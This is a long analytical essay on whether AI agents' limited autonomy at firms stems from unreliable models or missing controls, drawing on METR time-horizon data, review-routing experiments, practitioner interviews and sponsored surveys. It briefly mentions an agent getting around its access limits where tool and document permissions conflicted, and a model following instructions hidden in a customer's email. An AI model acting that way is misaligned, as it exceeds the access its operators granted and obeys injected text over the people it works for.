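METR (2026) checked its own methods, and the results show why the estimates vary so much. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to nine hours, even though this improved the model's record. The S-shaped curve fitted to the results requires near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and raise the predicted success rate on long tasks. METR also tried a version that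 caps success at 99.5%, partly because people fail about one trivial task in 100 to 200. If agents have a similar ceiling, they can't reach 99.9% success even on the shortest tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another irregularity in 228 of METR's tasks. For AI systems, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, although it rises steadily for shorter and longer tasks. The 23-minute estimate falls in this range, where a tiny change in the required success rate can change the estimated task length a lot.

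Time horizon estimates are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as the spread between people, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

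For some decisions the uncertainty doesn't matter. Suppose a refund takes a clerk five minutes and the curves apply to refunds. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would get about 0.2% of refunds wrong with a constant failure rate, and about 2% with k = 0.6. Both are below the 4% error rate at which a $2 check on a $50 loss pays for itself. If a supplier dispute takes an hour, the error rates are 2.5% and 9%, both above the 1% at which a manager's review is worthwhile. In either case, the retailer should let the agent pay refunds alone and have a manager review the disputes.

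Handling 1,000 refunds is a short task done 1,000 times, so a longer horizon helps the retailer only if it means fewer errors on short tasks. It seems to, since Ord notes that k has changed little as models have improved, while failure rates have fallen for tasks of every length. If a model's horizon grows from one hour to 27, its success rate on a one-hour task rises from 50% to between 91% and 97%, depending on the curve. METR's horizons are lengthening quickly, so if firms limit autonomy mainly because of errors, they should have had more and more reason to relax those limits.

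People also fail short tasks. The same analysis gives METR's human testers a k of about 0.37, so a person would fail more of the very short tasks than an agent with the same horizon. The testers had to work as quickly as possible and lacked the background an employee would have, so a firm's own staff probably make fewer mistakes. Still, the comparison somewhat supports the view that firms trust clerks because of the controls around them.

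### Knowing which answers are wrong

An agent's stated confidence can help a firm decide what to review if the agent gives lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, a property called discrimination. Good calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right, isn't enough. An agent that states 90% confidence in every refund and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk choose which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on their customer-service test but not on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as browsing the web and working with files.

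Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review an agent needs to reach a given level of reliability. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers. In their test, an agent audits medical records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan and the later readings, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the clinical definition. It answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence.

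Sixteen systems each audited the same 750 cases, which the researchers split at random into two halves. They used one half to choose a confidence threshold for each system. Answers at or above the threshold stand, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the agent and the clinician together is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.9

Here c is the share of answers that stand without review, and a is the share of those answers that are right. The 0.9 reflects an assumption that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the cases they receive. Every review costs the same in this setup, so the cheapest policy reaches the target with the fewest reviews.

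The target was 76% reliability, but the researchers required 81% on the first half of the cases, because a threshold chosen to suit one set of cases tends to do worse on new ones. They then applied each threshold unchanged to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

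Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6% of its cases to qualify, while GPT-5.4 needed it on 39.2%. The reported results imply that Sonnet 5 got about 84% of its unreviewed answers right and GPT-5.4 about 78%.

The value of this ability is clearer next to two extremes. If clinicians could somehow review only the wrong answers, either system would need very little review to reach 81%. If they reviewed cases at random, it would need a lot:

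| System | Review needed if only wrong answers go to clinicians | Review using stated confidence | Review needed if cases go at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 9% | 30% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 39% | 48% |

The middle column comes from the held-out cases, and the others are calculated from the formula. An agent whose confidence carried no information would have to be about 77% accurate to reach 81% with as little review as Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence therefore helps as much as nearly five more points of accuracy would, which is about half the gap between the most and least accurate systems in the test.

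Accuracy still affected how much review an agent needed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which tied for the highest accuracy at 75.7%, qualified with the least review, at 21% and 22%. Kimi-K2.7-Code, the least accurate at 65.9%, needed 68%. But across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with discrimination, so a firm couldn't use an accuracy ranking to identify agents that are good at flagging their own errors.

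GLM-5.2 was the only system that didn't qualify. It was as accurate as the leaders and sent only 11% of cases to review, but its reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out bad luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a clinician, because none of its five confidence levels gave a workable threshold. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination but needed review for 62% of cases, compared with 34% for the equally accurate MiniMax-M3. Qwen's available thresholds were also too far apart, so it overshot the target, reaching 87%.

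A target of 76% is low, and the leading systems almost reached it without review. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to clinicians. That result is weak evidence about the agents, because the target plus the five-point margin equals the 90% accuracy that the study assumes for clinicians. Nobody measured how accurate clinicians are on these cases, which are likely to be harder than average. If clinicians got only 80% right, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify, but Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got 68% right.

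### Work that is harder to score

Both sets of tests used models older than today's best, but newer models still fall short on ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. One group's research tasks are a narrow sample, but a firm that chose between these models by benchmark score alone would have missed a large difference.

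METR's tasks are tidier than most office work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Its November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

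Part of the reason may be reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and is easier to apply where a program can check success. If so, agents will tend to be weakest at the work that firms find hardest to verify. Unreliable models and difficult verification would then limit agents' autonomy on many of the same tasks, and it would be hard to tell which one a firm was responding to.

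Tests can also miss rare but expensive mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. They ran each task five times, for a total of 130 runs. An agent that makes a catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 refunds has an 88% chance of making none in 130 runs. If each such mistake costs $20,000, it adds $20 to the average cost of a refund, compared with $1 of ordinary losses in the earlier example.

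The retailer would need about 3,000 test runs without such a mistake to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 refunds. A spending cap enforced by the payment system would rule out the $20,000 loss without any testing. For rare and severe errors, adding a control can take much less work than showing that the model is reliable.

### Whether firms respond to test results

These tests show that agents still make too many errors for some unattended work, particularly long tasks and tasks that call for judgment. But unreliable models are the main obstacle only if firms also base agents' autonomy on those error rates. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a pilot to live use, but their tests provide no evidence that firms do this.

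Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 nearly tied on accuracy in the clinical audit, so records of how hospitals use them could show whether unreliable models or missing controls hold back autonomy. If hospitals base autonomy on measured reliability, they should review fewer cases with Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4 in this kind of audit. If they go by accuracy rankings, they should review about the same number with either model. If missing controls are the obstacle, they should review every case with both, because nobody has set up the routing or decided who is responsible for an unreviewed verdict.

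## Interviews with the people who build and run agents

Most teams that run agents have no set of test cases with known answers, so they can't use test scores to decide how much autonomy to give an agent. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users, and 15 of them relied on user feedback, monitoring or live comparisons between versions instead. Researchers therefore have to ask these teams why they keep people involved, and the answers depend on whom they ask.

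### Short runs and human checks

Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents at agent-focused events and through LinkedIn, Discord and X between July and October 2025, and received 306 valid responses. Their main results cover the 86 people who said their agent was in production or a pilot. In the version of their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they describe the survey as a survey of those 86 people. Every question was optional, so the best-known figures are based on fewer than 86 answers. The interviews ran from April to November 2025 and covered 14 agents in full production and six in pilots.

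| Reported figure | Base | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 41 of 60 survey respondents | Steps the agent can take before it needs a user's input |
| 70% rely on prompting off-the-shelf models | 14 of 20 interviewed teams | Teams that did no further training of the model |
| 74% depend mainly on human evaluation | 23 of 31 survey respondents | Teams that use human checks, often with other methods |

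The first figure is a weaker measure of autonomy than it seems. A step is a single action, such as a model call or a tool call. A refund agent needs only about four steps, so it could be among the 68% whether or not a clerk approves the payment.

"Mainly" is too strong a word for the third figure. Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output, and 52% also ticked methods that use a model as the checker. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people try to make the agent fail before release. Some of the 74% may therefore have nobody checking individual outputs in daily use.

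Agents still in development ran for more steps than those in production or pilots. Pan and colleagues think teams deliberately tighten the limits as release approaches. It's also possible that agents with short runs are more likely to be released.

### What builders mean by reliability

The finding that reliability is the top challenge comes from a question that only 29 respondents answered. They ranked five categories by importance "for ongoing development and production deployment". Eleven of them (38%) put core technical performance first, and another 12 put data quality or system integration first. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share for core technical performance could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

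The categories also make the result hard to use. Core technical performance includes speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability. Testing and security fall under system integration, and liability falls under governance. Permissions, monitoring and rollback don't appear. A respondent who thought missing controls were the main obstacle had no single category to choose.

Much of what the teams described in interviews was the difficulty of finding out whether the agent was right. One team spent months writing about 40 test scenarios and another six months getting to about 100. If its agent passed all 100, the team could be 95% confident only that the agent fails in fewer than 3% of such cases. That would be enough to stop reviewing the $50 refunds in the earlier example, where review costs more than it saves once the error rate is below 4%, but not the supplier disputes, where the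 threshold is 1%.

Three other teams struggled to fit their agents into the automated tests they run on ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs and a program can't easily judge whether those outputs are right. "Reliability" in this study therefore covers both errors and the difficulty of detecting them, so the study supports the verification explanation about as well as it supports the claim that models make too many mistakes.

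Compliance and user trust ranked fourth of the five categories overall, and security was a secondary concern in the interviews too. Pan and colleagues attribute this to where the agents work. Of 67 respondents, 52% had built agents for their own organization's employees, and people supervise many of the systems. But 69% of 29 respondents said their agents retrieve confidential data, so the agents still pose some risk. Builders would probably rank security higher if their agents could do more.

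### Designing around unreliable agents

Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed structure to follow. One insurance agent always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It can decide how to do each part, including whether a case needs a person, but it can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent works in an isolated sandbox with strict automated checks on its output.

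Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used sandboxes. One of these teams has an agent that rewrites old code and tests it in a copy of the live system, and only changes that pass the checks go further.

Seven teams had a second model score the agent's answers in live use. Answers above a set score went through automatically, and the rest went to an expert, who also reviewed a sample of the high-scoring ones (5%, for example). Some firms therefore already use a confidence score to decide how much people review, much like the routing that Chatrath and colleagues tested on medical records.

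These designs all make up for an unreliable model, but they have opposite effects on autonomy. Read-only access stops the agent from acting, while routing by score lets most answers through unreviewed. A team might choose read-only access because its agent makes too many mistakes or because the team has no good way to undo them, and we can't tell which from the design alone.

One team tried to give its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but the agent could get around those limits when the permissions on different tools and documents conflicted. This points to a missing control, because a more accurate model wouldn't have resolved the conflict.

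### The respondent's job and the missing failures

Builders may name reliability as the obstacle because their job is to fix the agent's errors. Most of the survey's respondents were software and machine-learning engineers, who may never meet the lawyer who decides what the agent is allowed to do.

People with other jobs do give different answers. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 successful AI deployments between August 2025 and February 2026, when many of the same models were in use. Of the hardest challenges they named, 77% concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning processes, and they consistently called the technology the easiest part. In 42% of the deployments, the choice of model was fully interchangeable. Pan and colleagues' teams mostly tested the leading models and picked the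 best. The comparison isn't clean, because the 51 deployments include older kinds of machine learning, but it's hard to believe that the respondents' jobs had no influence. (Larger surveys of executives produce yet another ranking.)

Both studies also chose deployments that had succeeded, so their teams could only report obstacles that hadn't stopped them. Pereira and colleagues report that security stopped none of the projects they studied, but a project that security had stopped couldn't have qualified. Similarly, if a legal department blocks an agent before anyone builds it, there is no builder to survey. Choosing successful deployments also leaves out agents that firms abandoned for making too many mistakes.

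This bias probably leads Pan and colleagues to understate both obstacles, and it's unclear which they understate more. They find that core technical performance ranked first at every stage of development, including prototypes. This is some evidence against the idea that governance stops most agents early and so disappears from the results, although the results still exclude agents stopped before the prototype stage.

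Successful deployments can show that a firm doesn't need a fully reliable model to use an agent. Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed the exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved the output. They caution that the tasks in the two groups may differ. A sensible firm would drop approval first where errors are rare or do little harm, so the gap doesn't mean that other firms would gain as much by dropping it.

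### Twelve companies on a six-level scale

A study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden looks more directly at agents that firms have tried but not put into production. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development and placed each company on a scale by the most advanced practice it had in production.

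| Level | What the AI does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals use their own tools | 0 |
| 1 | Company-provided assistants help with tasks | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents pass work to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rebuild software themselves | 0 |

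At level 2, agents wrote documentation, reviewed code and analyzed faults, and a person, a test or some other safeguard checked their output before it went further. No participant described an agent completing a whole stage of the development process alone. Even the level 3 company needed people to judge whether the output made sense.

Four of the companies had given agents more autonomy in experiments than in production. One, which works under safety regulation, built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, rated how severe each one was and produced a table of requirements. A person evaluated only the final result. The company couldn't rely on the system for safety work because nobody could document the limits of its behavior. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

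Another company used agents to review code in its proprietary languages and said this cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. But it did not let agents run the whole process in production.

The study is small, and its participants came through professional networks that favored people who already knew about AI. One person spoke for each of four large companies, so other departments at those companies may have gone further. Companies in the Software Center, a research partnership, paid for part of the work.

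### The capability–deployment verification gap

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Context management:** the information an agent needs is scattered across code, documents and regulations, and there may be more of it than the agent can use at once.
- **Proprietary content:** models do worse on a company's own languages, hardware and protocols, which rarely appear in their training data.
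- **Non-determinism and qualification:** the agent's behavior varies, and tests can't establish that its output does what the company intended.
- **Data confidentiality:** some information can't leave the company, which often means using a smaller local model.

They combine these into what they call the capability–deployment verification gap, which has two parts. "Information asymmetry" means the agent lacks the company knowledge it needs to judge what is appropriate. "Qualification absence" means the company has no scalable, automated way to certify the agent's output when tests and fixed rules can't show whether it is right. The two depend on each other, because a checker also needs the company's knowledge to recognize a correct answer.

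This gap fits neither of the simple explanations, because the missing control is one that would establish whether the agent is reliable. If the company with the risk-assessment agents got a much better model overnight, the agents would make fewer mistakes, but the company still couldn't document the model's weaknesses. Perfect permissions, logs and rollback wouldn't show whether a severity rating was right. In the overnight test, this company behaves like one whose obstacle is the amount of work it takes to verify agents' output.

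The information half of the gap is easier to close. A better model can read more documents at once, and a company can organize its documents for the model it already has. Confidentiality makes it harder to tell whether the model or the company's own arrangements are at fault. A company that keeps its data in-house may have to use a weaker model, so its engineers will see more errors and blame the model. But the company might use a stronger model if it had an arrangement with an outside provider it trusted with the data.

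The argument about non-determinism is less convincing. Engineers are also unpredictable, and companies let them assess risks without a complete list of their weaknesses, relying instead on training, experience and a second reviewer. If safety rules allowed a company to qualify an agent by its track record, as it would a person, the gap might narrow without any technical advance. But the company would need a long enough record for each version of the model, which is difficult when providers replace their models every few months.

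### What human review is worth

In both studies, people do most of the final checking. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe human review as both the trusted gate and a bottleneck. Two of their participants said that on complex or unusual tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging the agent's version.

The amount of code to check is also growing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues, including one with a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 50 hours to read 15,000 lines. The paper also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task, but those people understood the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend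 the code without the agent.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review, so they checked it less thoroughly. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

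If that is common, approval rules are weaker evidence that models are unreliable. A firm that requires approval because it distrusts the model should care whether the reviewer finds the errors, while a firm that mainly needs somebody to be responsible may be satisfied with a signature.

### Interviews about older models

Pan and colleagues' interviewees named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all models from 2025. METR's time horizons have lengthened a great deal since then, so complaints about how often agents fail are now dated, and a ten-step limit that made sense in 2025 may be far too strict for a current model.

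The complaints about checking are probably less out of date. With a new model, an insurer still doesn't learn of a wrong decision any sooner, and a company still needs somebody who can confirm the right answers for its test cases. *Agentic AI in Industry* appeared in May 2026, after several generations of model improvements, and its participants still said that agents' work had to pass human review. But the paper doesn't date its interviews, so it can't show how the companies responded to any particular model.

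Some firms are also slow to change models. Several teams in Pan and colleagues' study kept older models running alongside newer ones because they had built their tests and surrounding software around the old model's behavior, and a sudden switch could make the output worse. One company in the Chalmers study needs access to old versions so it can reproduce past results. Firms like these may still be running agents from 2025, with the limits their builders set at the time.

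## Surveys of executives and the interests of their sponsors

Executives decide which actions agents may take without approval, and surveys can reach thousands of them. But most of these surveys come from companies that want to sell to those executives. The sponsor picks the respondents, writes the questions and decides which answers to publish, so it can shape the result without making anything up. For example, a company that sells monitoring tools and asks only about monitoring will probably find that firms need more of it.

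### Surveys by firms that sell advice

Gartner sells research and advice to technology executives. In its 2025 survey of IT application leaders, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were at least considering fully autonomous ones. Much of the gap comes from Gartner's definition, which counted an agent as fully autonomous only if it needed no human oversight. A refund agent that pays customers by itself would not count if a supervisor reviewed a sample of its payments each week.

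The respondents doubted both the models and the controls. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations, and only 13% strongly agreed they had the right governance structures for agents. In another Gartner survey (2025), 45% of marketing technology leaders said vendors' agents fell short of the promised performance, and half said their own organizations lacked the necessary technology and data.

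The survey of IT leaders dates from May and June 2025, and Gartner's closest 2026 figures measure other things. In April, Gartner (2026) announced that only 13% of organizations think they have the right governance for agents. This appears to be the 2025 result with "strongly agreed" shortened to "think", which leaves out everyone who merely agreed. The same announcement refers clients to Gartner's own reports on governance. Gartner also surveyed 469 chief executives and other senior leaders, 27% of whom expected their organizations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028, according to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability*. That figure measures ambition, and the fieldwork ended in 2025.

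Deloitte, which sells consulting and audit services, surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents. According to Deloitte, the others lack controls such as clear limits on which decisions agents can make alone, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record every action. A retailer with a strict spending limit but no live monitoring might not call its governance mature, although the limit alone could be enough control for an agent that issues $20 refunds.

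In the same survey, 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, so immature governance hasn't stopped firms from planning to use them. EY (2026), which sells assurance and risk consulting, likewise announced in a September press release that firms were deploying autonomous systems faster than they were building controls. Both results show that good controls are scarce, but to show that this holds autonomy back, the sponsors would have to compare firms that have good controls with similar firms that don't.

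### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

Plumb reports that 27% of the 140 respondents to the August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat said their organizations already let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review. Another 20% said their organizations were building toward this within a year, and 35% said theirs ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The rest had no autonomous agents (16%) or were unsure (2%).

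Among firms with autonomous agents, the first three shares become 32%, 24% and 42%. The first two add up to the 56% that allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

VentureBeat calls that second change statistically significant, but significance tests assume random samples, and these respondents chose to take part. Only about 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, so even with random sampling, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

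The higher proportion of final purchasing decision-makers in the August survey does not explain the fall. They made up 53% of respondents, up from 44% in July, but they favored unreviewed changes more than other respondents did in both months, so their greater number should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share in favor fell from 88% to 61%.

A similar survey in June makes the trend harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* put the share at 66% of 157 respondents, so July's 75% would be a rise. If the June figure covers only firms with autonomous agents, the share fell ten points from June to August, which chance could explain. If it covers all respondents, the matching August figure is 47%, a fall of 19 points. Answers to other questions also changed quickly. Machine Learning Times reports that only one respondent in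 twenty fully trusted automated evaluation in June. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that this share nearly tripled in July.

Neither of the main explanations for limited autonomy predicts such a large fall in one month. Models didn't become much less reliable between July and August, and firms didn't lose their controls. Respondents might have learned something about their agents, or the August group might have been more cautious. VentureBeat doesn't identify a cause, but Plumb notes that the survey took place before the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, so the essay can't be the cause.

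Spending plans changed much less. The share of respondents who expected human review to be the reliability investment that grew most over the next year went from 31% in July to 30% in August. Production monitoring went from 30% to 26%, automated evaluation from 19% to 21%, and safety and policy evaluation from 16% to 11%. If firms had become much more cautious in a month, we might have expected the share for human review to rise.

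The 61% figure is the share of firms that had at least one customer-facing failure in the past year after a passed test. A firm that releases 50 agent features, each with a 2% chance of failing this way, has a 64% chance of at least one such failure, so the figure doesn't mean that tests miss most faults.

August's figure of 61% doesn't clearly show that failures became more common, either. The share was about half in June and July, but those figures seem to cover all respondents, while August's covers only organizations that test before release. If a fifth of August's respondents didn't test, 61% of the rest would be about half of all respondents.

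In July, the firms that had experienced these failures were the most likely to be removing people from the process. This is probably because firms that give agents more autonomy have more chances to see them fail, rather than because failures made firms more trusting.

VentureBeat has less of a stake in the answer than a software vendor, but it sells news and runs a technology conference, as it acknowledges in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. Survey results that show a sharp change also make a better news story than results that stay stable.

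### Five surveys by sellers

Software vendors and consultancies have a more direct interest in which barrier comes first. The software company ChapsVision surveyed large firms for Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* describes Caylent's survey, and Martin's (2026) *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* covers one by the data company Denodo. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* covers IBM's survey with Oxford Economics. Pogorelec reports the consultancy Avanade's survey of 3,600 decision-makers.

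| Sponsor | What it sells | Sample | What the question was about | Main barrier reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChapsVision | AI agents and data software | 740 leaders at firms with at least 5,000 employees | Barriers to implementing agents | Reliability and hallucinations (43% or 78%) |
| Caylent | Amazon cloud services | 200 leaders already exploring agents | Who inside the firm blocks agents | Security teams (54.5%) |
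| Denodo | Software that gives AI access to company data | 850 executives | Data problems in deploying AI | Data security and access controls (67%) |
| IBM | AI software and consulting | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | What delayed "AI-driven action" | Governance, risk or compliance (75%) |
| Avanade | IT consulting | 3,600 decision-makers at firms with over $500 million in revenue | Biggest barriers to becoming an AI leader | Security, governance or regulatory concerns (36%) |

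The percentages aren't comparable because each sponsor asked a different question. In Avanade's survey, 36% of respondents put these concerns among the biggest barriers, so another barrier may have ranked higher.

### Does the barrier match the product?

Denodo sells governed access to data, and the barriers it published from its survey are all about data: securing it, finding it and processing it fast enough. Its vice president of product marketing concludes that "data readiness has become the defining factor", but a survey about data can't show that data matters more than the model.

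Small changes in wording also affected the reported figures. In April, Denodo said that 63% of organizations had significant trouble identifying trustworthy data or preparing it for use. In September, it reported 56% for finding trustworthy and relevant data. Both figures come from the same study, but the higher one also includes trouble preparing data.

Caylent's result also suits its business, which includes building the cloud systems that agents run on. Its chief technology officer says the remaining problem is "authority, not accuracy". The main support for this is the 83% who rated stronger guardrails at least as highly as model intelligence, but that figure includes people who rated the two equally and may think agents need both better models and better guardrails.

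Caylent's question about internal blockers is more useful because respondents could compare departments. Security teams came first at 54.5%, followed by compliance and risk at 48%, legal and procurement at 34.5%, and engineers at 16%. These figures show who objects but not why. A security team might block an agent because nobody can limit its permissions, or because the model follows instructions hidden in a customer's email.

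ChapsVision is the clearest exception. It sells AI agents, yet its respondents' most common complaint was that agents are unreliable. Its answer options also included governance and control of agents, so respondents could choose between the two main explanations. In the report's chart, 78% chose reliability and 39% chose governance. When ChapsVision asked what agents needed before they could do more valuable work, 47% chose higher accuracy and 34% chose better monitoring and traceability. Among firms with true agents in use, 55% chose accuracy.

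The report's numbers aren't consistent, though. Its text gives 43% for reliability, 42% for security and privacy, and 40% for accuracy, while its chart gives 78%, 66% and 51%. Reliability leads clearly in the chart but is almost tied with security and privacy in the text. One set may count only respondents' top few choices, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

ChapsVision also sells a remedy for the problem it reports. Its report argues that agents are unreliable because they can't reach enough of a company's knowledge, and its software connects them to that knowledge. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* names complexity, reliability and resilience as the barriers, then recommends making monitoring, which Dynatrace sells, the main layer of control. A seller can present almost any barrier as a reason to buy its product, so a match between the barrier and the product is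 weak evidence of bias.

Two surveys produced results that are bad news for their sponsors, which sell automation, so these results deserve somewhat more weight. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for running IT systems. In that survey, 90% of respondents wanted to use agents for autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% said their organizations didn't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval, and the most technically skilled respondents were the most pessimistic. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored a 2025 survey of 603 leaders, only 6% of whom fully trusted agents to run core business processes by themselves (Fortune, 2025).

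IBM's result is less closely aligned with its business interests. Its survey report emphasizes that only 18% of heads of AI have full control over investment decisions. The 75% figure for governance delays is also hard to interpret, because "AI-driven action" could mean an agent changing a record or a manager acting on an AI forecast. The delays hadn't kept agents from working, since 48% said agents could start and complete tasks across workflows.

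Sponsors seem to influence survey results mainly through what they ask. Surveys about data find data problems, and surveys about guardrails find demand for guardrails. ChapsVision let respondents choose between unreliable output and weak control of agents, and unreliable output came first. That matches the answers of the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed, but ChapsVision's is a single survey with two sets of numbers.

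### Wanting faster approval and better control

In Avanade's survey, 87% of respondents said AI projects need faster authorization for their companies to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also said the way their company approves, monitors and controls AI needs to be more effective. That means about 79% of all respondents said both.

These wishes are compatible, because a process can be both slow and ineffective. Suppose a retailer's committee takes six weeks to approve a refund agent, and after that nobody looks at what the agent does. The retailer could speed up approval and improve control by automatically approving agents with a $20 limit and monitoring their payments. The committee would then have more time for larger risks.

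The question is about authorizing projects, a step in delegation, not about whether a person should approve each refund. A manager could want the committee to decide within a week and still want a clerk to check every payment.

A separate question found that 87% of all respondents wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. If both questions measure the same wish for better control, 91% of the respondents who wanted faster authorization had that wish, compared with about 60% of those who didn't want faster authorization. This suggests that firms in a hurry feel the lack of controls most, as the controls explanation predicts. But some people agree with most survey statements, which would also produce this pattern.

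Among respondents at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% wanted a better approach, compared with 70% at larger companies. The larger companies may already have better controls, or their managers may be more satisfied with what they have.

Among companies in Avanade's survey that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems as a result, and 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. These problems may have made the companies more careful.

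### What counts as an agent in production

Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, collected estimates of how many organizations have agents in production. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, reports 57%, Forrester 24% and Deloitte 11%. A project at MIT reports 5%, and the consultancy Capgemini reports 2% "at scale". Solozobov attributes the range to different thresholds for what counts as production. The samples differ too, since people who use LangChain's tools are much more likely than most to have built an agent.

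The choice of threshold can change the result as much within one survey. ChapsVision reports in its text that 51% of firms have agents in live production, but its chart shows 76%, apparently because the chart includes firms in initial production. Only 24% had deployed what ChapsVision considers a true agent, which chooses its own steps and uses tools, and only 10% had several agents working together. Most of the rest had assistants, chatbots or software that follows set steps. Only 13% of respondents said they could easily tell an agent from a chatbot marketed as one. ChapsVision benefits from a strict definition because it makes competitors' products look inferior, but its doubts about self-reported adoption are reasonable.

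The meaning of "autonomous" also varies. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of 501 US leaders expect most agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with humans overseeing them. Under Gartner's 2025 definition, an agent that needs that oversight isn't fully autonomous.

The term "human oversight" covers a similar range of practices. ChapsVision says about 90% of firms validate agents' output with human oversight, but that figure includes 19% that use monitoring dashboards and 16% that make spot checks. Only 17% have a person involved at every step. Another 36% have a person review outputs, which could happen before or after an action takes effect. The share of firms that mainly rely on approval before the agent acts could therefore be between 17% and 53%.

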